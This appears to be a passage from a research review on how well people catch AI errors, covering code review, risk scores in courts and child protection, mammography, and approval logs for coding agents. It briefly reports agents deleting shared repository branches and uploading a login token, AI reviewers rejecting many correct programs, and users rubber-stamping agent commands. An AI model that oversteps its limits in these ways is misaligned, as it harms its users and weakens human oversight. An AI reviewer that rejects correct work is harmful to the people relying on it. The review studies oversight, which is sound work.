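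On short programs, AI reviewers can have the opposite problem and reject correct code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers that had to explain each problem and propose a fix accepted only 0.8% of faulty programs but rejected 16% of correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 programs were faulty, these reviewers would flag nearly all 20, along with about 157 correct ones. A developer would have to dismiss roughly eight false alarms for every real bug, which is a very different job from searching for bugs the AI missed. Neither benchmark included human reviewers, so the results show which AI errors people would have to correct but not how well they would correct them.

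### Changing only the label

People might also check a draft differently because they believe an AI wrote it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested this with managers in human resources and finance. They surveyed 1,261 managers, 857 of whom went on to the experiment, and analysed results from 813. The managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors.

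Managers in the same field all saw the same documents, and only the introduction was randomized. It attributed the drafts to an AI tool the manager had used, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 whom the manager supervised, or a human employee called Alex. Managers who believed the drafts came from an AI tool caught 41% of the errors, and about 70% of their flags were correct. The other two labels changed the average catch rate by less than one percentage point. Given the sample size, a true difference of more than about four points is unlikely.

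The label did seem to matter to the 23% of surveyed managers who reported that their organization already lists AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. Their catch rate was 37% when the drafts were labeled as an AI tool's work and about 7 points lower when they were labeled as an AI employee's. The paper's headline figure, a 16% fall in error catching, refers to F1, which also counts unjustified flags. With the AI employee label, these managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI.

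They also asked for a second reviewer more often, in 72% of cases compared with 50%. In the experiment, managers who asked for one won extra prize tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more. Since most managers caught fewer than half, asking was often the right decision. In a real firm, the extra review might make up for some of the weaker checking if the second reviewer checked more carefully than the first.

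If this group made up the same share of managers in the experiment as in the survey, it had about 190 members, or only about 60 for each label. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or company size could explain the result, and found no similar drop for any of them. But this comparison does not appear in the public part of the trial's registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), and the full analysis plan is not public. The result needs repeating before firms base a policy on it. The labels may also have had less effect than they would at work, because nearly a quarter of the managers in the AI tool group could not correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents.

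#### Teachers and a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. A list next to the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct. For half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the mark was too harsh and should have been 8. For the other half, only one was correct, so the mark was too lenient and should have been 2. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and asked each teacher what mark the exercise deserved.

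The study measured how far the teacher's mark was from the fair one, which shows how fully teachers corrected the error but not whether they noticed it. When the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, teachers ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.58 points when it was labelled as an AI's. That gap of 0.20 points is about 14% of the distance under the colleague's label. After adjusting for differences such as region and subject, Goulas and colleagues estimate the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. For the lenient mark, the distance was 1.93 points with a colleague's label and 1.81 with an AI's, which was not a statistically significant difference.

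Teachers therefore corrected harsh marks less fully when the marks were labelled as AI's, but this difference was small compared with the error they left under either label. Although the list made the fair mark easy to work out, teachers on average left almost half of a three-point error in place even when they believed a colleague had made it. Some may have disagreed that four correct answers out of five deserve exactly 8 points. Others may not have tried very hard, since the survey took about seven minutes and earned only a €0.50 donation to charity.

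Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label's effect on harsh marks to teachers' belief that the AI was competent and responsible for its decisions. This explanation is uncertain because teachers answered the questions about the grader after choosing a mark. They also rated the AI's ability lower, on average, than the colleague's. The effect appeared stronger among younger teachers and those confident with technology, but the estimates for some groups overlap too much to be sure they differ.

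#### What a label experiment isolates

Both experiments used the same material, with the same errors, under each label, so any difference in results must come from what people believed about the source. This makes the experiments good tests of automation bias. The managers missed nearly 60% of the errors even when they thought a person had written the drafts, which suggests that automation bias was not the main reason for their low catch rate.

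Because the researchers planted the errors, these experiments can't show how well people catch the ones that AI really makes. If a firm replaces its junior analysts with an AI whose drafts contain fewer but more plausible errors, the catch rate may fall because the errors are harder to recognize, because reviewers have grown used to finding none, or because they trust the AI more than they trusted the analysts. A label experiment measures only the effect of trust. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the better AI received both different recommendations and a more flattering description of them, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

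A firm could separate these effects by having reviewers check real drafts from both the AI and the analysts, and randomly attributing half of each to the other source. Comparing how reviewers did on the same kind of draft under different labels would show the effect of believing that the AI or an analyst wrote it. Whether AI errors are harder to catch would show up in a comparison of AI and analyst drafts that carried the same label. The firm would have to deceive its reviewers about who wrote some of the drafts, so it would need the same kind of advance agreement as a programme of seeded errors.

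## Randomized trials of AI advice in running services

Courts, child-protection agencies and a cancer-screening programme have tested AI advice on real cases, where a wrong decision can put someone in jail or leave a child in danger. A computer randomly assigns each case to staff who see the advice or staff who don't, and researchers track what happens to the people involved. If outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the advice caused the difference.

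The result of a randomized trial usually doesn't show how often staff catch the AI's errors, because it combines the benefit of the good advice they followed with the harm of the bad advice they followed.

### Better results with fewer errors caught

Suppose an agency runs a trial with 1,000 cases in each arm. The AI scores every case, but reviewers see the scores in only one arm. A later audit finds that the AI scored 900 cases correctly and 100 incorrectly in each arm. The figures in the table are invented.

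| Right decisions | Staff without advice | Staff with advice |
|---|---|---|
| On the 900 cases the AI scored correctly | 720 (80%) | 810 (90%) |
| On the 100 cases the AI scored wrongly | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| Overall | 780 (78%) | 840 (84%) |

The agency would report that AI advice raised accuracy by six percentage points. But staff with advice caught only 30% of the AI's errors. Those cases were not simply too hard, since staff without advice decided 60% of them correctly. Overall, the advice prevented 90 mistakes and caused 30. Staff with advice also overturned 90 correct scores, so they were less accurate than the AI alone.

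To separate the results like this, the agency has to record hidden AI scores for the cases without advice and use the same method in both arms to find out which scores were wrong. It also needs a large trial, because only wrongly scored cases count towards the catch rate. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a trial with 4,700 cases contains about 47 wrong scores per arm. With the usual 80% power, such a trial could detect a change in the catch rate only if it were nearly 30 percentage points or more.

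Deciding which scores were wrong can also be difficult. Many public services use risk scores, which give a probability, and a single case rarely proves a probability wrong. If a child given a 48% chance of entering foster care stays at home, the score may still have been right. Researchers therefore have to choose a cut-off and treat scores above it as recommendations to act. But a score that the software miscalculated, as happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is wrong whatever happens to the child.

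### Outcomes that depend on the decision

When a judge releases a defendant, the court learns whether that person commits another crime before trial. If the judge keeps the person in jail, nobody finds out what would have happened. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that random assignment solves part of it.

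Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI recommends releasing 600 of the 1,000 defendants in each arm. Judges who don't see the recommendation release 500 of the 600, and police later arrest 60 of them for a new crime. Judges who see it release 540, and police later arrest 75 of them. Because a computer assigned the cases at random, about the same number of defendants in each arm would have committed a crime if released. The judges who saw the advice therefore released about 15 more of the defendants for whom it was wrong.

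The catch rate is uncertain because nobody knows how many of the 600 recommendations were wrong. The minimum is 75, the number of arrests in the second arm. The maximum is 135, which adds all 60 defendants whom the judges in that arm did not release. If 75 were wrong, seeing the advice cut the catch rate from 20% to zero. If 135 were wrong, it cut the rate from 56% to 44%. Across that range, the advice lowered the catch rate by 11 to 20 points, give or take chance variation.

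The method assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if a judge told a defendant about a high risk score and the defendant behaved differently as a result. The method also assumes that seeing the advice in one case does not change how the judge decides the next.

When AI writes up a medical consultation from a recording, an auditor can check the note against the recording whether or not the doctor edited it. A hospital could randomly assign consultations to AI drafts or to notes the doctor writes alone, keep every draft, and have auditors count the errors in the drafts and in the signed notes. Comparing each AI draft with its signed version would show what share of the AI's errors doctors caught. Comparing the signed AI notes with the doctors' own notes would show whether signing an AI draft leaves more errors in the record than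 writing the note from scratch.

### Bail decisions in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a written promise to return or to require cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the official received a risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of these hearings. One formula used age and criminal history to score the person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A second formula turned the scores into a recommendation. These formulas are much simpler than modern AI, but the official could likewise follow the advice or override it.

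In a first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues found that the assessment had little overall effect on decisions. In the final results, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), Griffin, Danser and colleagues found a modest shift towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% went free without cash bail when the official saw the assessment, compared with 58% when the official did not. But 28% of all defendants whose hearings included the assessment committed a new crime, compared with 27% of the others, which was not a significant difference. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial disparities also did not change significantly.

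Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the crime rate did not change, though neither is certain. The scores hardly distinguished people who would miss a court date or commit a crime from those who would not, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If that estimate is right, the 13-point shift among people who scored 5 would have changed the behaviour of fewer than one in 100 of them. Even perfect decisions could then barely have lowered the crime rate, so the unchanged rate is very weak evidence of how well officials judged the recommendations.

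#### Were the overrides right?

Ben-Michael and colleagues examined the decisions themselves, using interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the decisions differed from the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Official did not see it | Official saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Release without bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

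Officials who saw the recommendation departed from it less often, but still released nearly half of the people for whom it advised cash bail.

These overrides were better than obeying the recommendation every time. Following it automatically would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. How much better the overrides were depends on how harmful needless bail is compared with a wrong release. For new violent crime, the official's own decisions are clearly preferable if needless bail is at least about a third as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit such a crime. For missed court dates, they are clearly preferable only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. Below these thresholds, the data don't show clearly which approach is better, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no weighting of the two mistakes between 1 to 100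 and 100 to 1 that favoured the recommendation alone.

Seeing the AI's recommendation did not make officials better at choosing whom to release. They made about the same share of wrong decisions with and without it, including in cases where it advised cash bail. Their skill in overriding it seems to have come from what they already knew about the defendant.

According to a later paper on child protection, the Dane County analysis covers a single judge, so another judge might respond quite differently. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also identifies large gaps in what researchers know about how responses vary between judges.

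### Risk scores in child protection

Child-protection agencies receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. In one large Colorado county, teams of about six social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which reported families to visit, and they choose about 30%. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a 17-month trial there with 4,681 children. For a random selection of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score was based on the family's past contact with social services and not on the new allegation, which the team read separately.

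Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure harm to the children. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer injury admissions (0.034 fewer per child, compared with 0.166 in the control group). If access had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (*p* = 0.068). The paper's abstract reports a 29% fall, which doesn't match its results table. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046), although Grimon and Mills had registered only its components in advance. The result is encouraging, but a repeat of the trial could plausibly find no benefit.

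#### Departing from the score

The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. They investigated about as many families as before, and a child's chance of a visit hardly depended on the score, with or without the tool. The tool would appear to have made no difference if it were judged only by how often decisions agreed with the score.

Teams with access to the score chose different children for investigators to visit. Investigators, who were not supposed to see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to it, compared with 6% when the team did not. Among the children whom teams decided not to visit, those assessed by teams with the score also came to slightly less harm afterwards. This suggests that these teams had become better at recognizing which children were safe.

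Among children with the highest possible score whom the teams did not visit, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above the average when the score was hidden, but only about 0.1 above it when teams could see the score (*p* = 0.07 for the difference). Teams that saw the highest score and still decided against a visit were therefore mostly leaving alone children who faced little more danger than average.

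Grimon and Mills conclude that forcing teams to visit every child with a top score would have added little. They also estimate the effect of visiting the 30% of children with the highest scores and ignoring the teams' judgement. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this would probably not have kept children safer than letting teams who could see the score decide, although the estimate is imprecise.

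The teams' notes may help explain why. When the score was available, the notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely by about the same amount to use words such as "new" and "prior" that distinguish current events from past ones. Grimon and Mills think the score spared the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty, which fits this explanation.

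Unlike the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, the social workers also had information that the algorithm lacked, which may explain why their overrides turned out better.

None of this gives a catch rate. If a child with a high score receives a visit and comes to no harm, the hospital records don't show whether the score was wrong or the visit protected the child.

#### Following the highest scores

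*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a different response in a 14-month trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors there used the score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

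Both Northampton and Colorado saw a benefit, but decisions moved closer to the score only in Northampton. The agreement rate alone is therefore not proof of automation bias or of good oversight. Some of the additional foster care placements in Northampton may also have been mistakes. Fewer later reports would not reveal them, since a child in foster care is less likely to be harmed at home whether or not the placement was necessary. Repeat reports are also a noisy measure. In Colorado they did not fall significantly, even though the combined index of hospital visits did.

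#### What workers say about scores they reject

In another Colorado trial, in Douglas County, researchers analysed video recordings of the meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) covers the discussion of 207 reports of maltreatment. The team had a score for some of these reports. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they tended to say that the algorithm relied too much on a family's past or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

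The workers correctly objected that the algorithm relied heavily on history, but that objection applies to every score, so it doesn't help a team identify the wrong ones. A useful objection is more specific, for example that the parent responsible for the earlier reports no longer lives with the child. The transcripts record which kind of reason workers gave, but not whether the children were safe when workers took no action. Being on camera may also have made the workers discuss the scores more carefully than usual.

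The influence of a score may also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where teams could see scores in morning meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not in afternoon ones. The study covered about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 but was not a randomized trial. Teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports when they could see scores, and the effect was strongest in the first months. A trial that lasts a year or so may therefore overstate how much staff will rely on the advice later. Grimon and Mills saw no such decline over the first three quarters of their trial, though their estimates for each quarter are rough.

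### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial was much larger, with about 106,000 women. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI arm, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also provided decision support during the reading.

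Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The rest were *interval cancers*, diagnosed between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI arm, but the difference was not statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

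This is the strongest evidence so far that people and AI together can do better than people alone in a running service. Counting interval cancers also avoids part of the selective labels problem, because a cancer that radiologists miss is usually found later. But the AI arm differed in the number of readers as well as in the advice, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. The overall sensitivity also does not show how radiologists handled the software's mistakes.

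#### Cancers with a low score

If the software scores a mammogram with cancer below 10, only one reader checks it, and that reader may already expect a healthy image. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version of the software used in MASAI on past mammograms from Norway. That version gave scores below 10 to 12.9% of the cancers that screening had detected and 55% of the interval cancers. A newer version reduced the share of screen-detected cancers scoring below 10 to 6.5%, but left the share of interval cancers almost unchanged.

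The Norwegian shares allow a rough estimate for Sweden. Of every 100 cancers in the standard arm, two radiologists found about 74 and missed 26. If the same shares applied, the software would have given scores below 10 to about 10 of the cancers they found and 14 of those they missed. Two radiologists without AI would therefore have caught about 10 of the 24 low-scored cancers, or roughly 40%. The question is whether one radiologist who knows that the score is low catches fewer.

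The overall improvement is consistent with either a rise or a fall in the catch rate for low-scored cancers. If radiologists in the AI arm found 90% of the cancers that scored 10, they must have caught about 50% of the low-scored ones to reach 80.5% overall, which would be a rise. If they found 95%, they caught only about 34% of the low-scored ones, which would be a fall. Even a trial this large would have only about 85 low-scored cancers per arm, enough to detect a fall of around 20 percentage points but not one of six.

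Some of these cancers could not have been caught, because some interval cancers grow quickly and are not visible at screening. In those cases, neither the software nor the radiologist made a mistake. A fair catch rate would include only cancers that specialists can see when they re-examine the original images. Ideally, those images would be mixed with images of healthy women so that the specialists don't know which women were later diagnosed.

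#### False flags

Radiologists do not seem to have been misled when the AI made the opposite error and gave a healthy woman a high score. The trial's interim results covered 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, radiologists called back 2.2% of women for further tests in the AI arm and 2.0% in the standard arm. In each arm, 1.5% of all women screened were called back and turned out not to have cancer.

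The workload figure suggests that radiologists dismissed most high scores. Standard screening takes 200 readings for every 100 women. A cut of 44% leaves 112, so about 12 women in 100 had a second reading, presumably because they scored 10. Radiologists called back only about 2 in 100, so they judged at least four out of five of these high-scored mammograms to be normal. They clearly did not treat a high score as an instruction to call a woman back, but dismissing one is less significant than overruling a recommendation to treat, because a score of 10 only flags the mammogram for a closer look.

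*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set threshold, radiologists discussed the case even if neither reader had flagged it. This design shows how many of the AI's misses people catch when it cannot influence them, but not how many they would catch after seeing a low score.

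A screening programme could measure both by asking radiologists to record one opinion before they see the AI score and another afterwards. The records would then show each time a radiologist suspected a cancer but dropped the suspicion because of a low score. The first reading would take up some of the time that the AI is meant to save, so a programme might do this only for a random sample of mammograms. The sample would have to be very large because cancers are rare. At the detection rate in the AI arm, 10,000 mammograms would include only about 80 cancers, of which perhaps 19 would have a low score.

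## Real AI failures and records from deployed systems

Randomized trials of AI advice rarely show which of the AI's errors staff caught, but accidental software failures and activity logs sometimes do. If someone can later reconstruct what the software should have produced, researchers can look up how staff handled each wrong output. This evidence is weaker in one respect, because the cases affected by the failure were not chosen at random.

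### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing a risk score for most reports to the staff who decide which ones to send for investigation. Two statistical models estimated each child's chances of entering foster care and of being reported again. The software put both estimates on a scale from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. If a child scored 18 or more for foster care, the software flagged the report for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

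Many of the scores were wrong. The software looked up each family's history in the county's databases at the time of the call, and a fault made some of these queries return zero. A family with a long record could appear to have none. The county later found and disclosed the fault.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen up to December 2017. Staff investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged wrongly. Assuming the recalculated scores are correct, staff caught 43% of the wrong flags. They also overrode about a third of the correct flags, though this was not always a mistake, because they had to consider more than the score.

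The response to scores that were too low was much clearer. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

#### What staff could see besides the score

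The staff had heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. Many had also learned the job before the score existed. The case supports human review because staff had this information independently of the score. Software that automatically closed low-scoring reports would have dropped families whom staff chose to investigate.

The staff corrected individual cases but do not seem to have noticed that the software was failing. They saw the score but not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led staff to trust that summary and stop opening the records.

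#### The later analysis

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova analyzed the same data again in a later paper, which shares the main title *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They counted 10,946 reports on which staff had seen a score and were free to decide. The displayed score exactly matched the recalculated one in only 22% of these reports, although most of the others were close. It was too low in 53% and too high in 24%. The table, calculated from their counts, shows what happened to the mandatory flags.

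| | Should have had a flag | Should not have had a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Staff saw a flag | 891 | 41 |
| Staff saw no flag | 1,958 | 8,056 |

The fault therefore removed more than two thirds of the flags that staff should have seen, but added very few. With only 41 wrong flags, the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If the first analysis used a similar number, chance could easily explain the gap between 57% and 66%.

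Staff investigated roughly 77% of the reports that should have had a flag, whether or not the flag appeared. But most of the families whose flag was missing still had a fairly high score on the screen, so staff could still see some indication of the risk.

Wrong flags may have misled staff. After adjusting for the type of allegation, the staff member and the month, Fogliato and colleagues estimate that a wrong flag and the inflated score behind it multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4 (*p* = 0.02, above the paper's significance threshold of 0.01). The families investigated because of such flags also seemed less likely to need services. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since staff may have followed wrong flags less often than correct ones and still investigated more of these families than they would have without a flag.

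#### What an accidental fault cannot establish

The Allegheny fault did not affect families at random, unlike the scores in the randomized child-protection trials. Some queries wrongly returned zero, which made a difference only when the true value was not zero, so the fault mainly affected families with a history. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the features of the case. Staff may have investigated these families because they were visibly at higher risk, without judging that the score was wrong.

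The recalculated score could also be wrong about a child, because it is only what the model should have displayed. Whether a family needed services is known only if staff sent someone to investigate. The records are good evidence that staff did not follow the scores blindly, but they cannot show how much harm the wrong scores caused or what staff would have done with the right ones.

### Errors logged during X-ray experiments

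A log can also record errors as people and AI agents work together. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept every message from three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, totalling more than 50 hours. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that used a powerful X-ray source to map thin films of tiny crystals. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew the results.

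Afterwards, AI models searched the messages for corrections and traced who had introduced each error and who had first caught it. The errors arose naturally during real research. The table shows how many of the agents' errors the scientist caught.

| Session | Specialist agents' errors | Lead agent's errors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 24 (12%) | 12 of 53 (23%) |
| Second | 8 of 64 (12%) | 4 of 73 (5%) |
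| Third | 15 of 57 (26%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |

These percentages are shares of the errors that somebody caught, so they are not catch rates. If another 57 errors by the specialist agents went unnoticed in the third session, the scientist would have caught 15 of 114, or 13%. The figures could also understate the scientist's ability, since agents corrected some errors before the scientist had a chance to catch them. Some errors were minor, as between 32% and 41% of all corrections only cleared up a mistaken statement and required no change to the work.

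The numbers are small and come from one scientist, one instrument and one set of agents. One more catch in the first session would have raised the scientist's share of the specialist agents' errors from 12% to 17%. The tracing is also imperfect. A person who checked 21 of the reconstructed corrections agreed with every step in 18.

The log is more informative about the kinds of error that people and agents catch. In the third session, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. One of the agents found and fixed the fault in the code. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure. The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 logged errors, which included a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor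 of ten.

The scientist found these faults by looking at the experiment's results, just as the hotline staff found theirs by opening the original records. A reviewer who checked only the agents' report that the setting was correct would have approved the setting.

### Approval records from coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents have far larger records of people's decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can be set to ask for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

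Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate does not prove it. The share of prompts that users reject is

*r* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

where *p*, *c* and *f* are again the error prevalence, catch rate and false alarm rate. The company knows only *r*, which is 3%. Out of 1,000 prompts, users reject 30, and the table shows four situations that would produce that number.

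| Wrong commands | Wrong commands rejected | Good commands rejected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29 | 100% |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 30 | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% |

If 3% or fewer of the commands are wrong, the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%. A high approval rate implies a low catch rate only if wrong commands are common. If 10% were wrong, for example, reviewers could catch at most 30% of them.

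Dangerous commands are probably much rarer than that. Anthropic tested an automated check on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. The company counts these blocks as false alarms. In a separate test on 52 real cases of dangerous actions, the check missed 17%. Even if all 40 blocked actions had been dangerous and the check had missed others at that same rate, the total would be about 48 in 10,000. Commands that trigger a prompt may be riskier than average, but the estimate suggests that the approval rate provides almost no evidence of how well users catch dangerous commands. The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the commands may have improved.

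Anthropic's internal incident log includes one case in which an AI agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster.

#### Actions that nobody reviews

Approval records also leave out actions that users have chosen not to be asked about. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

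Experienced users seem less likely to review each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on an Anthropic study, says that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeds 40% by the time users have completed 750 sessions. It also reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching more closely, or they may let the agent run and step in only when something has visibly gone wrong. An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error, since they might stop the agent to add a requirement they forgot.

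#### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic measured a catch rate with a seeded error. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured, and approving the prompt did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, but would have allowed 6 that testers rejected.

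Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have read the least from the start.

The 13.6% comes from a staged work experiment, so it doesn't measure how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. The testers were probably less careful because they had no code of their own to lose, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, as in the hand-hygiene studies. Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making automated checks the default on several of its plans. The article gives no false alarm rate for the testers. Still, the test conditions alone are unlikely to explain such a low catch rate for an obvious danger.

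If 0.5% of real prompts were dangerous and users caught 13.6% of them, those catches would be 0.07% of all prompts. The other 2.93% that users reject would be ordinary commands they did not want. Users would approve 97% of prompts overall, but they could also approve 97% if they caught every dangerous command.

Anthropic's other comparison is weaker because users chose which mode to use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks. But users who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

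#### What developers look at

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but approve nearly every individual command. This suggests that they are not approving everything out of habit. It does not show that they catch more errors in plans, because a user may reject a sound plan in favour of another approach.

Interviews with developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues in July and August 2025 help explain the difference. The developers put a lot of effort into agreeing a plan with the agent, rarely watched it work, and reviewed the result afterwards. Several treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. An agent that departs from a good plan can therefore introduce an error that the developer has no reason to look for.

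Developers reviewed the agents' code more closely when more was at stake. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, while others let agents work almost unchecked on prototypes. Another had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit." A record of that review would show a thorough inspection, even though the developer admitted they couldn't judge code in that language. Each correction also creates more work, because the agent may change other parts of the code while fixing the one the developer pointed out.

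The interviews cannot provide a catch rate. The developers also gave agents mostly small tasks, so their habits may be different for the day-long tasks that agents now often complete.

### Fabricated citations

Language models sometimes cite works or court cases that don't exist. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on two invented cases. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order and the trial judge had signed it. The appeals court suspected, but could not confirm, that generative AI had produced the text. The false citations got past a lawyer and a judge, and the order took effect, so this was an escape. It isn't publicly known whether either of them tried to look up the citations.

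Reviewers at scientific conferences have missed similar errors. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and the computer-security conference USENIX Security contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented.

Cases like these prove that reviewers miss AI errors, but not how often. The conference figure is a share of accepted papers, and calculating a catch rate would require the number of papers with invented references that reached reviewers. If 100 accepted papers contained invented references, reviewers might have spotted the problem in 10 others or in 1,000. Similarly, lawyers who find and delete a false citation in a draft usually don't report it.

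Invented references are one of the easier natural errors to count, because software can check whether a cited work exists. A conference could run this check on every submission, including those it rejected, and then search the reviews for mentions of the invented references. This would show what share of them reviewers caught, without anyone having to plant errors.

### Finding growths after months with AI

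Staff at the Allegheny hotline could check the scores partly because many of them had learned to do the job without them. People who work with AI for long enough may lose some of that ability. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel.

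The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Before, they found at least one precancerous growth, or adenoma, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they were using AI for some of their other patients, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

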